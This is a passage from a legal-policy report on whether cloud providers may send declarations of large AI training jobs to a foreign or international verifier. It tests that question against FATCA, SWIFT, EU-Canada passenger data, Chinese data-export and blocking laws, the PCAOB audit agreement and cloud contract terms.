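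The OECD's Common Reporting Standard of 2014 uses the same route but selects people by where they owe tax instead of by nationality. More than 100 countries and territories take part and exchange data on over 100 million accounts a year. FATCA affects far fewer Europeans, but still hundreds of thousands, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026). Many are "accidental Americans", who have US nationality because of where they were born but no other real tie to the country.

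An accidental American and an association of accidental Americans complained to the Belgian data protection authority in December 2020. In May 2023 the authority prohibited the finance ministry from processing the complainants' data under the agreement. The ministry had relied on Article 96 of the GDPR, which preserves treaties concluded before 24 May 2016 if they complied with the EU law of that time. The authority's chairman said in *Belgian DPA prohibits the transfer of tax data of Belgian “Accidental Americans”* (2023) that the article doesn't excuse governments from renegotiating old agreements. An AI agreement would be new, so governments couldn't rely on Article 96 to defend it.

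The Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, annulled the decision in December 2023 and sent the case back to be decided by a panel with different members. According to Agence Europe, the authority hadn't adequately explained why it disagreed with its own inspectors, who had found the transfers lawful. The *Unofficial Summary of Decision* by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that has campaigned against FATCA, adds that the wrong body within the authority had made the decision. Neither account suggests that the court itself found the transfers lawful.

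The new panel again found the transfers unlawful in April 2025. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 79/2025* (2025) reprimanded the ministry and gave it a year to comply. The panel expressly declined to ban the transfers because they carry out an international commitment, though some press reports called the decision a ban.

The panel objected that the agreement's stated aims, improving tax compliance and implementing FATCA, were too general to count as a purpose for using someone's data. It also found the transfers disproportionate, because Belgium reports American customers every year without any sign that they have evaded tax. The agreement exempts accounts below $50,000 but lets banks report them anyway, which the panel took as evidence that the IRS didn't need that data.

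Belgian legislation had fixed some of these faults, for instance by limiting how long the ministry may keep the data. This didn't satisfy the panel, because Belgian law doesn't bind the IRS. The panel wanted the treaty itself to contain the promises about what happens to the data abroad, or at least to refer expressly to a binding national law that contains them.

The ministry's current notice is dated 21 April 2026, three days before the one-year period ended. In it, the ministry tells customers what it sends and how to obtain a copy. This partly addresses the panel's complaint about poor information, but a notice can't add the missing safeguards to the treaty.

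The government had also appealed again. In November 2025 the Market Court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice of the EU, as the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025) announced. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) lists them, and several are directly relevant to an AI agreement. The Market Court asks whether safeguards must be in the treaty or may be in the law that implements it, whether the GDPR's public-interest exception can support automatic transfers, and whether it matters that the other country sends comparable data back. PPC Land expects a ruling in 2027 or 2028.

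The Court of Justice could still side with the Belgian government. France's highest administrative court upheld an equivalent agreement in 2019. The Brussels judges gave that ruling less weight because it came before a 2022 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that tax authorities may not collect personal data in a general and undifferentiated way. In that case, a Latvian tax office had demanded the details of everyone advertising cars on a website.

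According to Newman's *Transfer of US citizens' bank data sparks debate in Brussels court* (2025), a ruling against FATCA could also apply to other automatic exchanges with the United States. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports one campaigner's concern that draft EU legislation could suggest that existing limits on large, systematic transfers no longer cover tax data.

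### Payment messages

SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries messages between banks about who is paying whom and how much. It handled roughly 11 million messages a day in 2006. SWIFT kept copies of the messages at a data centre in Virginia, and after the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain large numbers of them for terrorism investigations. Neither the banks' customers nor European regulators knew about this until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

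American law required SWIFT to make the disclosure and European law restricted it, which put SWIFT in much the same position as a cloud provider with a data centre in each jurisdiction. The Belgian privacy commission found in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, and the EU's other data protection authorities reached a similar conclusion that November. Droit & Technologies' *Le transfert de données bancaires à caractère personnel vers les Etats-Unis* (2008) describes the dispute as a clash between an American view that put counter-terrorism first and a European view that accepted the aim but insisted on respect for fundamental rights.

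SWIFT reorganised its network at the end of 2009 so that messages within Europe stayed in European data centres, where US subpoenas could not in practice reach them. The United States then needed Europe's agreement to obtain these messages. The European Parliament rejected an interim deal in February 2010, and a revised agreement took effect that August.

Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the Treasury has identified the data clearly, explained why it needs them and made the request as narrow as possible. If Europol approves, the request becomes binding in the EU as well as the United States, and SWIFT supplies the messages in bulk. Treasury analysts may search them only if they have reason to believe that the subject has a link to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one appointed by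 the EU, can block a search. The Treasury must delete messages within five years unless a search has extracted them.

The check worked poorly at first. A November 2010 inspection by Europol's data protection supervisors found that the written requests were almost identical and too abstract to verify. The Treasury had given some Europol staff further information orally, on condition that they took no notes. The supervisors therefore couldn't tell whether Europol had been right to approve every request. A later inspection found better documentation, though the supervisors still described the transfers as massive and regular. Europol also receives leads from the American programme, so it has an interest in the transfers continuing.

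### Air passengers

Airlines flying from the EU to Canada send the Canadian border agency their booking records, which include passengers' itineraries, contact details and means of payment. The agency runs automated checks on the records to select people for closer inspection. About 28 million travellers flew between Canada and the EU in the year to March 2015, and the checks contributed to 178 arrests.

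The EU and Canada signed an agreement on transfers of air passenger data in 2014, but the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to review it before it took effect. Wery (2016), in *L’accord PNR (données des passagers aériens) avec le Canada est-il illégal ?*, reported that the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought several provisions violated fundamental rights.

The Court largely agreed in Opinion 1/15 of July 2017. It accepted that airlines could send every passenger's data before arrival, because leaving some people out would make it harder to find suspects whom the authorities didn't yet know about. Its objections concerned the terms:

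- Some fields were open-ended, including "all available contact information" and a space for general remarks.
- The agreement allowed transfers of sensitive data, such as information revealing religion or health, without a sufficient justification.
- Canada could use the records for loosely defined purposes besides fighting terrorism and serious international crime.
- The rules on automated checks didn't ensure that the criteria were reliable and non-discriminatory, or limit which databases officials could compare with the records.
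- Officials could use the data after a passenger had entered Canada without fresh grounds and prior independent approval.
- Canada could keep data on all passengers for five years, even those who had left and gave no cause for concern.
- Canada could pass records to other countries that lacked equivalent protection.
- Passengers had no right to individual notice when officials used their data after arrival.
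- The agreement allowed an authority that might not be fully independent to supervise the scheme.

The EU and Canada signed a replacement agreement in October 2024. It still covers every passenger, but it restricts the data Canada may keep after passengers leave and requires independent approval for most later uses.

### Applying the tests to the specimen

The disputes produced six tests for sending people's data abroad: a clear law, a stated purpose, limited fields, a retention period, independent oversight and redress. Suppose version A's declaration contains all nine fields and goes to an international verifier outside the EU.

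Version A currently has no clear legal basis. A provider that sent the contact's name because an American statute required it would repeat SWIFT's mistake. A treaty and an Irish statute would together provide a legal basis, but the drafters would still have to decide which of the two should contain the safeguards. The Court of Justice may eventually accept safeguards in national law. Until it does, the treaty should contain every promise the verifier has to keep.

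An agreement "to promote AI safety" would state its purpose as vaguely as FATCA does. A better clause would limit use of the data to checking whether any developer had exceeded 10²⁴ operations in a training run. It should also explicitly prohibit other uses, such as enforcing export controls, because an American official who learned through the verifier that a cloud customer had a Chinese parent company would have an obvious reason to use the information that way.

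Most of the nine fields are narrow enough, but two need better definitions. "Login IP addresses" could mean a single address or a log of every engineer's connections for 90 days, and "payment source" could mean the name of a bank or a full card number. The form should have no space for general remarks.

The criteria for declaring customers also have to fit the purpose. American nationality is weak evidence of tax evasion, but a job's size is directly relevant to a limit on training, so a verifier has good reason to ask about any job above the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The threshold would have to be binding on providers, because otherwise they might also declare customers below it, as Belgian banks can.

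A lower threshold would be harder to defend. The draft's lower threshold, 10²² operations, is only about 6,900 chip-hours at the specimen's speed and utilisation. A tenant running 290 chips would reach it in a day, so the declarations could include university groups and many small companies. The verifier might reply that it needs the smaller jobs to detect a training run split among several providers. Opinion 1/15 partly supports that argument, because the Court let Canada screen all passengers to find the few who might pose a risk. But the verifier could look for split runs using company names alone, without anyone's contact details.

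The retention period could differ by field. The verifier needs the contact's name only while it has questions about the job, so the treaty might require it to delete the name when it closes the file, or after perhaps a year at the latest. The verifier could keep the company's name and chip-hours for longer, to add up a developer's use over time. FATCA sets no such limit for data held by the US, and the ministry's notice only refers to US law on this point.

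The agreement would need an independent supervisor, separate from both the verifier and the Irish office that forwards the file. The Belgian panel rejected a system in which tax authorities review one another. Routine declarations have fixed contents, so nobody needs to approve each one. Prior approval would be useful if the verifier later asked for records that the provider had kept back, such as detailed login histories. Europol's experience shows that such requests need specific written reasons, so that someone else can check the decision afterwards.

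The contact in Germany would also need a way to see and correct the entry. The Belgian ministry can forward a customer's request to the IRS but can't guarantee an answer, according to its notice. Accidental Americans have rights under the US Privacy Act because they are citizens, but a German engineer generally wouldn't have those rights, so the treaty's own complaints panel might be the only remedy.

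### Where the comparison fails

Tax offices, the Treasury and border agencies collect data on very large numbers of people, most of whom have done nothing to attract attention. Declarations of large computing jobs would name only a few business contacts, so they are much easier to justify than FATCA, even if the Court of Justice eventually rules against the Belgian government.

The cases are less useful for the company fields, because the six tests come mainly from the rights to privacy and data protection. In 2010 the Court of Justice held in *Volker und Markus Schecke* that a company can rely on these rights only to the extent that its official name identifies an individual. FATCA reports include companies, but the Belgian complaint came from an individual and an association representing individuals. The decisions in that case therefore give little guidance on whether a government may send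 a German company's chip-hours abroad.

Yet misuse of the company fields could do more damage. One person's bank balance is of little use to a foreign government, but a rival state or company could learn a tenant's plans from the dates and chip-hours. Deleting the contact's name after a year would not reduce this risk, and a right to correct errors would be of little use to a tenant that mainly fears the disclosure of accurate figures.

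The SWIFT case comes closest to this problem, since payment messages also reveal companies' dealings. In July 2006 the European Parliament warned that access to them could lead to large-scale economic and industrial espionage. The 2010 agreement requires the US Treasury to store the messages securely, keep them separate from other data, and log its searches. An AI verifier could store records of chip-hours the same way and let its staff search them only to answer a specific question about compliance.

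## Clearing the declaration under Chinese law

In version C, the specimen job runs at a Chinese provider in China. Sending even the company fields to a foreign government would probably require the Chinese government's approval. Chinese law restricts some disclosures because of who receives the data and others because of what the data could reveal, and either kind of restriction could apply to the declaration.

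### Permission to answer a foreign authority

The main obstacle is Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give any data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval. Chinese officials must handle these authorities' requests for data under Chinese law and "international treaties or agreements concluded or acceded to" by China (translation in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021), or else under the principle of equality and mutual benefit. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers, classes the article as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from obeying foreign demands. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, repeats the rule for personal information.

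Article 36 applies to all data, sensitive or not. The law defines data as any record of information, so an invoice for 35.4 million chip-hours is covered. The provider can email that invoice to the tenant's accounts department in Germany, because ordinary business data may leave China freely, but it would need approval to send the same figure to a German ministry enforcing an AI agreement. Sending it in a routine declaration rather than in reply to a request makes little difference, because the ban covers providing data and doesn't mention who started the exchange.

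A company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the maximum rises to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the company can lose its business licence. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the maximum fine for a serious breach is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

The law doesn't specify which office gives the approval. The Ministry of Justice handles foreign courts' requests for evidence, and the securities regulator deals with its foreign counterparts. No office is clearly responsible for AI declarations, so a provider that wanted to comply might not know whom to ask.

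Beijing justifies these rules mainly by sovereignty. The law's stated aims include protecting people's and organisations' rights in data and safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests" (Zhou, Li and Chen 2021). China's Global Initiative on Data Security of September 2020 called on states not to make companies hand over data located in another state without that state's permission, and to use judicial assistance or other agreements when they need such data to fight crime. On this view, a government that wants records held in China should ask the Chinese government, not the company. The EU has similar worries about foreign orders, but Article 32 of its Data Act allows a provider to comply with some of them on its own judgment, while Article 36 of the Chinese law gives providers no such discretion.

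### Whether the verifier is a law enforcement authority

A foreign government office that checked compliance with an AI agreement would very likely count as a law enforcement authority, because the Chinese term, *zhifa*, covers administrative regulators as well as police. An American export control official who wanted a list of tenants would easily qualify.

It is less clear whether Article 36 of the Data Security Law covers an international body. The article refers to the authorities of foreign countries, and an organisation with many member states isn't an authority of any one country. The law also has no provision extending it to international organisations. China's 2018 law on international criminal assistance does have one, which suggests that lawmakers mention such bodies when they mean to include them.

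A provider would be unwise to rely on that argument alone. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) warned that Article 36 might cover even requests from private parties collecting evidence for civil disputes. Lawyers who think it might cover a private litigant are unlikely to advise a client that it excludes a treaty inspectorate. The argument would be weaker still if the inspectorate shared its files with member governments, because the provider would then be supplying foreign authorities indirectly.

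### What the treaty clauses allow

The treaty clause in Article 36 instructs officials but gives companies no permission of their own. If China joined an AI agreement that required declarations, its officials would have to handle them according to the agreement, but a provider would still need approval. The government could issue a standing approval for any declaration containing an agreed set of fields, so that providers would not have to apply separately for every job.

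The Personal Information Protection Law is more permissive about the conditions for exporting personal information. Article 38 lets companies follow the conditions set by a treaty or agreement that China has joined instead of the ordinary procedures. The network data regulations that took effect in January 2025 contain the same rule. An AI agreement could therefore set the conditions for sending a contact's name out of China, but the provider would also need approval under Article 41 if the recipient were a foreign enforcement authority.

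### The ordinary export routes

Without a treaty, a company that exports personal information normally uses one of three routes. It can pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), sign the regulator's standard contract with the recipient, or obtain certification from an approved body. Detailed rules on certification took effect in January 2026.

In March 2024 the regulator exempted many small exports from all three routes. A company needs none of them to send abroad the non-sensitive personal information of fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year. The specimen names one contact, far below the limit. Another exemption covers personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again without adding Chinese personal information or important data. The German contact's details might also qualify for this exemption.

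The specimen could fall outside the 100,000-person exemption for two reasons. Chinese law treats financial account details as sensitive, so if "payment source" meant the number of an employee's bank card, the provider would need the standard contract or certification. A foreign government is no more likely to sign a Chinese standard contract than a European one. The exemption also excludes operators of critical information infrastructure, whom the government designates and notifies. A large cloud company could plausibly be designated, and would then generally need a security assessment to export even one person's details.

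An exempt provider must still tell the contact who will receive the details and why, assess the effects on the contact, and have a legal basis for the disclosure. If that basis is consent, the contact must agree specifically to the export. A permanent scheme would do better to rely on the 2025 regulations, which permit exports that are necessary to perform a statutory duty. A Chinese law requiring declarations would create that duty, much as an Irish statute would supply the legal basis in version A.

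### When computing records become important data

The company fields and the chip-hours can leave China without any of these procedures unless they are "important data". The 2025 regulations define this as data about particular sectors, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked or misused. Exporting important data requires a security assessment, no matter how few people the data name.

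The definition of important data is vague, but under both the 2024 and the 2025 rules, a company doesn't have to seek an assessment unless an authority has notified it that the data is important or has publicly listed the data as important. A provider that had received no notice could treat the invoice for one job as ordinary data, but the authorities might send one once regular declarations to foreigners began.

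They would have reasons to. The specimen's cluster has a rated speed of about 16.4 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). China's industry ministry put the country's total AI computing power at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, so this cluster would have been about 2% of it. The ministry published that total, which suggests that Beijing doesn't regard national capacity as a secret. Sites, tenants and dates are more revealing, because declarations from every Chinese provider would show where the biggest clusters are, which developers use them, and when each developer began a large training run. Combined with the chip models in a separate declaration of facilities, they could also show how far China still depends on American chips. A 2024 national standard lists effects on China's technological strength and international competitiveness among the signs of important data.

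### State secrets and the amended Cybersecurity Law

The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, has more serious consequences, because supplying state secrets to a foreign body is a crime that can lead to life imprisonment. A state secret is a matter affecting national security or interests that officials have classified through a legal procedure. Subjects can include defence, science and technology, and economic development. A commercial job for a German company is unlikely to be a state secret, but a job for a weapons laboratory could well be.

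The 2024 revision also requires organisations to strengthen security for data that become a state secret when combined or linked. The national collection of declarations might therefore be secret even if each provider's declaration is harmless, and no single provider could tell. Only the government can resolve this, by deciding, before it joins an agreement, which facts about its clusters it is willing to declare.

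China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The amendments, which took effect in January 2026, raised the maximum fines and widened the government's power to act against foreigners who harm Chinese cybersecurity. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the new language on state support for AI as the most notable change. The new text also commits the state to building computing infrastructure. None of these changes prohibits the declaration, but they could matter to a verifier that wanted a live connection to a data centre's systems.

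### Rules against foreign jurisdiction

Other Chinese laws penalise companies for helping foreign governments enforce their restrictions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars anyone from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory restrictions that a foreign state imposes on Chinese citizens or organisations, and it allows those harmed to sue.

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two sets of regulations. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few new legal concepts in them and says they organise and selectively expand measures that China has developed since 2020.

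Decree No. 835 targets foreign extraterritorial measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the lawful rights of its citizens and organisations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Officials can formally identify such a measure and respond to it. RegFollower (2026) adds that the decree covers activities with an "appropriate connection" to China and creates a "malicious entity list". Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry soon followed the decree with a first blocking order, directed at US sanctions. Official commentary presents the decree as defensive and treats foreign extraterritorial measures as a form of interference, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s New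 Countermeasures Regulation* (2026).

These laws are directly relevant to the American rule that requires some chip exporters to list a Chinese buyer's remote users. The buyer would give the names to a private exporter, so Article 36, read literally, might not apply, but everyone involved would know that the list was going to Washington. If Beijing identified the American rule as improper, the buyer could face penalties in China for supplying the names and lose the chips if it didn't. Beijing might prefer not to act while Chinese companies want the chips, but a buyer can't count on that because the decision is up to officials, who can change their minds.

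Collecting the information could also be risky. Decree No. 834 restricts investigations of supply chains in China, and RegFollower expects this to affect firms that run background checks on companies. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (August 2026) warned that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might prohibit companies from obtaining ownership data for another American export rule, which was suspended at the time. Filling in the specimen's parent company field requires the same sort of inquiry.

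Providers would be much safer under an agreement that China had joined, since Beijing could hardly call compliance with its own treaty obligation a violation of international law. That protection might not last if the United States used the declarations to blacklist Chinese customers. China might join only if the agreement banned using the data for export controls, a ban that European law would also favour for privacy reasons.

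### Thirteen years of refusal over audit papers

The United States has already obtained regular access under these laws to Chinese audit papers, the sensitive files in which accountants keep the evidence behind a company's published accounts. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002, to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. It does so in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years China was the main exception.

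In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted access to audit papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*. WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information* lists national sovereignty and the protection of state secrets as China's main reasons for refusing access. A 2013 memorandum let American regulators request papers for particular investigations if the papers contained no state secrets, but it didn't allow for regular inspections. After a pilot inspection, the American regulators concluded that they weren't getting enough access, and the talks stalled.

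Chinese officials said they had cooperated during the same years. In Xinhua's *证监会坚决反对将证券监管政治化* (2020), the CSRC said that it had helped with the pilot in 2017 and had made several proposals for joint inspections since 2019. It sent a fourth version in August 2020, according to the website of China's State Council. The CSRC said China's "consistent position" was that inspections should go through a cross-border cooperation mechanism. Article 177 of the Securities Law supports that position. It prohibits foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China and requires official consent before anyone sends securities business documents abroad.

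Congress then set a penalty for refusal. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, a company's securities would be barred from trading in the United States if American inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. Chinese officials objected that parts of the act targeted China and politicised securities regulation. In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally found that Chinese authorities were obstructing its work. The finding covered 15 audit firms, whose clients included 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion. The CSRC replied, again on the website of China's State Council, that the report did not fully and objectively reflect China's position and efforts.

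### The agreement of August 2022

U.S. and Chinese regulators signed a "statement of protocol" on 26 August 2022, without an underlying treaty. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) notes that they didn't publish the text. Each side issued its own account. *柳暗花明* (2022), by 薛, 吴 and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, compares the two accounts and finds the same principles with different emphases.

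| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to inspect | The PCAOB decides alone, without consultation | The two sides discuss and coordinate their plans beforehand |
| Audit papers | Inspectors see complete, unredacted papers | Inspectors obtain the papers through Chinese regulators |
| Personal and other restricted data | View-only, but the PCAOB may keep what it needs to support its findings | Special handling procedures apply |
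| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to staff | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Later use | The PCAOB may pass information to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for all its purposes | The agreement specifies how sensitive information may be used |

Most of these differences can be reconciled. The PCAOB could choose which audit to inspect without consulting the CSRC, then notify the CSRC, which would collect the papers and attend the interviews. Each government could truthfully tell its public that it had kept control of the part it cared about most.

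The American and Chinese accounts of how secrets would be treated are harder to reconcile. The American side said that nobody could withhold or redact anything in the papers for any reason. But *Cooperation and win-win results*, in the state magazine Beijing Review, said that companies wouldn't have to provide papers related to China's national economic security.

Davis Polk suggests how both statements might be true. The CSRC gave companies the main responsibility for protecting sensitive information, and they could keep state secrets out of what they gave their auditors. The inspectors would then see a complete file that had never contained the secrets.

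China also changed its own rules. Under the 2009 restrictions, on-site inspections were to be carried out mainly by Chinese authorities, and foreign regulators were to rely on the results. In April 2022, four months before the agreement, the CSRC proposed removing that requirement, and the final revised rules took effect in March 2023.

### The inspections in Hong Kong and what followed

The Americans tested the agreement before accepting that it worked. According to a December PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), more than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits and chose them from the kinds China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They added one of the eight after learning something new on the first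 day of fieldwork.

The inspectors read thousands of pages on site. They also asked Chinese officials to transfer documents to them, once halfway through and once at the end, to test that part of the agreement. The officials met both deadlines. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its finding of obstruction.

The CSRC welcomed the decision. In a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022), it stressed that the Americans had obtained the papers through the Chinese regulator and that the Chinese side had given personal information special treatment under the agreement.

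Some Chinese experts were less comfortable with the audit cooperation. Che and Zuo (2023), in *中美中概股审计合作中的数据安全研究*, saw benefits but also risks to national security. They worried about important data leaving China, the rules on storing data locally, and American inspectors passing data on to others. A Chinese reviewer of an AI agreement would probably raise all three concerns.

The PCAOB does seem to have had real access. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which it would have been unlikely to find if the files had been cleaned up for the inspectors. That November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

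American confidence has since weakened. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether access to Chinese companies' auditors was robust. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement.

The inspections continued anyway, and now also take place on the mainland. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched one in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). It was the first mainland visit by a PCAOB head since the agreement began, and the American side repeated that it wouldn't lower its standards there, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

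### What an AI verifier could copy

The threat to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges was probably the main reason for the agreement. The PCAOB credits the act with giving it leverage, and the timing supports this, since more than a decade of talks had produced little before Congress acted. To approve the disclosures under laws that had become stricter in 2021, Chinese officials also needed a procedure in which a Chinese authority handed over the papers and restricted data was handled separately.

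An AI verifier could copy that procedure fairly closely. It would choose which jobs to examine, and a Chinese office would collect the records and deliver them unaltered. China already uses a national channel for its chemical declarations. The routine declaration could contain only the five company and job fields. If the verifier had doubts about a job, its inspectors could read the payment records and login histories at a secure site in China or Hong Kong and take away only what they needed to support a finding.

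Copying the trial period would also be sensible. The two governments could sign an agreement, test it for a few months on clusters China would rather not discuss, and make the remaining obligations depend on the result. The PCAOB kept the power to reverse its finding at any time, which gave Chinese officials a reason to keep cooperating after the first inspection.

Sampling would work less well for computing jobs than for audits. The PCAOB could judge audit quality from eight audits, but a verifier that checked eight jobs could miss the one that broke the limit. The verifier would need a declaration for every large job, so China would be disclosing something closer to an overview of its AI industry than to a sample of company accounts.

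The incentives are also different. Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and would have suffered directly if the talks had failed. A Chinese cloud provider gains nothing comparable from declaring its tenants, so the incentive would have to be something its government wants. Access to American chips is one possibility, though the United States could withdraw it and China hopes to need them less. Matching declarations from American providers might be a more durable incentive, and they would fit the principle of equality and mutual benefit in Article 36.

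Companies may have kept secrets out of the audit papers, and a verifier should be most wary of this tactic. A Chinese provider could likewise run a sensitive tenant's job on a separate system that leaves no ordinary billing record, then give inspectors every record it has. Full access to the files wouldn't reveal the job, so the verifier would still have to check the declarations against the site's chips and electricity use.

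## Contracts, trade secrets and the provider's promises to customers

A provider that has cleared the declaration with every government involved may still have promised the tenant confidentiality. Courts generally won't enforce a promise to break a valid law, so the contract matters most where the law permits the declaration without requiring it. This is probably true of Version B, because the Stored Communications Act seems to let the American provider send its records to a foreign verifier.

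### What the standard terms protect

The large cloud companies' published terms protect a customer's files better than they protect records about the customer. Amazon's cloud business promises in its customer agreement (AWS, 2026) not to disclose content to any government or third party unless the law or "a binding order of a governmental body" requires it. It must notify the customer unless notice would be unlawful. Content includes the results of a computation, and therefore model weights.

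Account information, such as names, email addresses and billing details, is not content and falls under Amazon's privacy notice. The definitions don't mention chip-hours, which are closest to billing details. The agreement's confidentiality clause binds only the customer and protects only AWS's secrets, which include non-public information about AWS's customers. A customer on these terms would struggle to show that AWS had broken the agreement by declaring the customer's name and usage, though privacy and trade secret law would still apply.

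AWS describes a more cautious practice on its page *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*. It gives customer data to law enforcement only under a legally valid and binding order, tries to send the requester to the customer first, and challenges requests that are too broad. AWS would probably challenge a standing request for every large job. The page also quotes the US Justice Department's position that foreign orders under the CLOUD Act must target specific individuals or accounts and may not collect data in bulk.

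Google Cloud protects any information a customer gives it that people would normally consider confidential. An order for 16,384 chips would probably qualify, but usage logs are less certain because Google generates them itself. The customer's name gets little protection because Google may use it in promotional material, though a press release or speech about what the customer does with the service needs written consent.

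Microsoft still posts a subscription agreement from 2019, but many business customers now sign its newer customer agreement. That agreement protects non-public information that a reasonable person would understand to be confidential, which probably includes the customer's chip-hours. Microsoft may disclose such information if the law requires it, but must first notify the customer if the law allows.

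CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, offers the weakest protection of the four in its standard *Terms of Service* (2022). It may disclose any information if it reasonably believes this is necessary to answer a "valid governmental request", which need not be a binding order. It may also name customers in its marketing. CoreWeave's *Data Processing Agreement* is stricter about personal data it handles on a customer's behalf, which might include a login history. CoreWeave needs prior written agreement to process this data outside the customer's instructions.

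### What the largest tenants negotiate

A company renting 16,384 chips for 90 days would probably negotiate its own contract. Two of CoreWeave's negotiated contracts are public in redacted form, because American securities rules require listed companies to file their most important contracts.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, makes even the existence of the contract confidential. CoreWeave may reveal OpenAI's identity to lenders that need to know it and accept equivalent confidentiality duties. Any breach of that clause counts as a material breach, which can allow OpenAI to end the contract if CoreWeave doesn't fix it.

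The OpenAI contract also limits what CoreWeave may record. The company can collect statistics on its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation, but no other data from its logging systems about how the service operates. CoreWeave would know how many chips OpenAI had reserved and how busy they were, but it might break the contract by analysing network traffic to work out whether a job was training or inference. If a treaty required declarations to include the type of job, the implementing law would have to require providers to collect the evidence as well as report it.

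CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, also from 2025, lets CoreWeave monitor Meta's use of the service and keep the statistics if they don't identify Meta. It is otherwise just as strict. It treats everything CoreWeave learns about Meta in connection with the contract as confidential, and it prohibits CoreWeave from confirming or commenting on information about Meta even if that information is already public. CoreWeave therefore couldn't voluntarily confirm to a verifier that a Meta cluster exists, even if the press had reported it.

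| Contract | Are the tenant's name and usage confidential? | What permits disclosure? | Must the provider give notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | Not clearly | For content, the law or a binding order | For content, yes, if legal |
| Google Cloud, standard | Name, mostly no; usage, arguably | Applicable legal process | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions |
| Microsoft, customer agreement | Usage, probably | A legal requirement | Yes, if legal |
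| CoreWeave, standard | Not clearly | A valid governmental request, among other grounds | The clause doesn't require it |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Yes | A court or government order, or a legal requirement | Reasonable efforts, if legal |
| CoreWeave with Meta | Yes | A court or government order, or a legal requirement | Reasonable efforts, if legal |

### When a demand counts as law

If CoreWeave sent the specimen declaration abroad because the company supported the aims of an AI agreement, naming the tenant would breach either negotiated contract. If an American statute required the same declaration, CoreWeave could file it without breach, provided that it tried to warn the tenant early enough for the tenant to object and disclosed no more than the statute required.

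In 2024 the US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies, objected to the Commerce Department's proposal on foreign cloud customers. Its *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* argued, among other things, that the rule could conflict with "longstanding contractual obligations". The council overlooked that such contracts would have allowed disclosures that a valid regulation required. Its point about the models themselves was better, because providers generally can't see them and customers would be unlikely to describe them for a report to the government.

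A demand from an international verifier is harder to classify. The OpenAI and Meta contracts permit disclosure on the order of a court or other "governmental body of competent authority". An organisation created by governments might count as a governmental body, but a treaty normally gives it authority over states, not companies. Google's wording is broader, because its definition of legal process includes requests made under any "valid legal authority". But Google may disclose only what that process requires, and a treaty that Congress hasn't put into domestic law probably doesn't bind Google. The provider should wait for a domestic statute or an order from its own government.

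None of the clauses specifies which country's law can require a disclosure. A statute of the country where the provider operates the cluster should qualify, because the provider has to obey it. A German statute would be a weaker justification for a disclosure from a cluster in Virginia, unless it also bound the provider.

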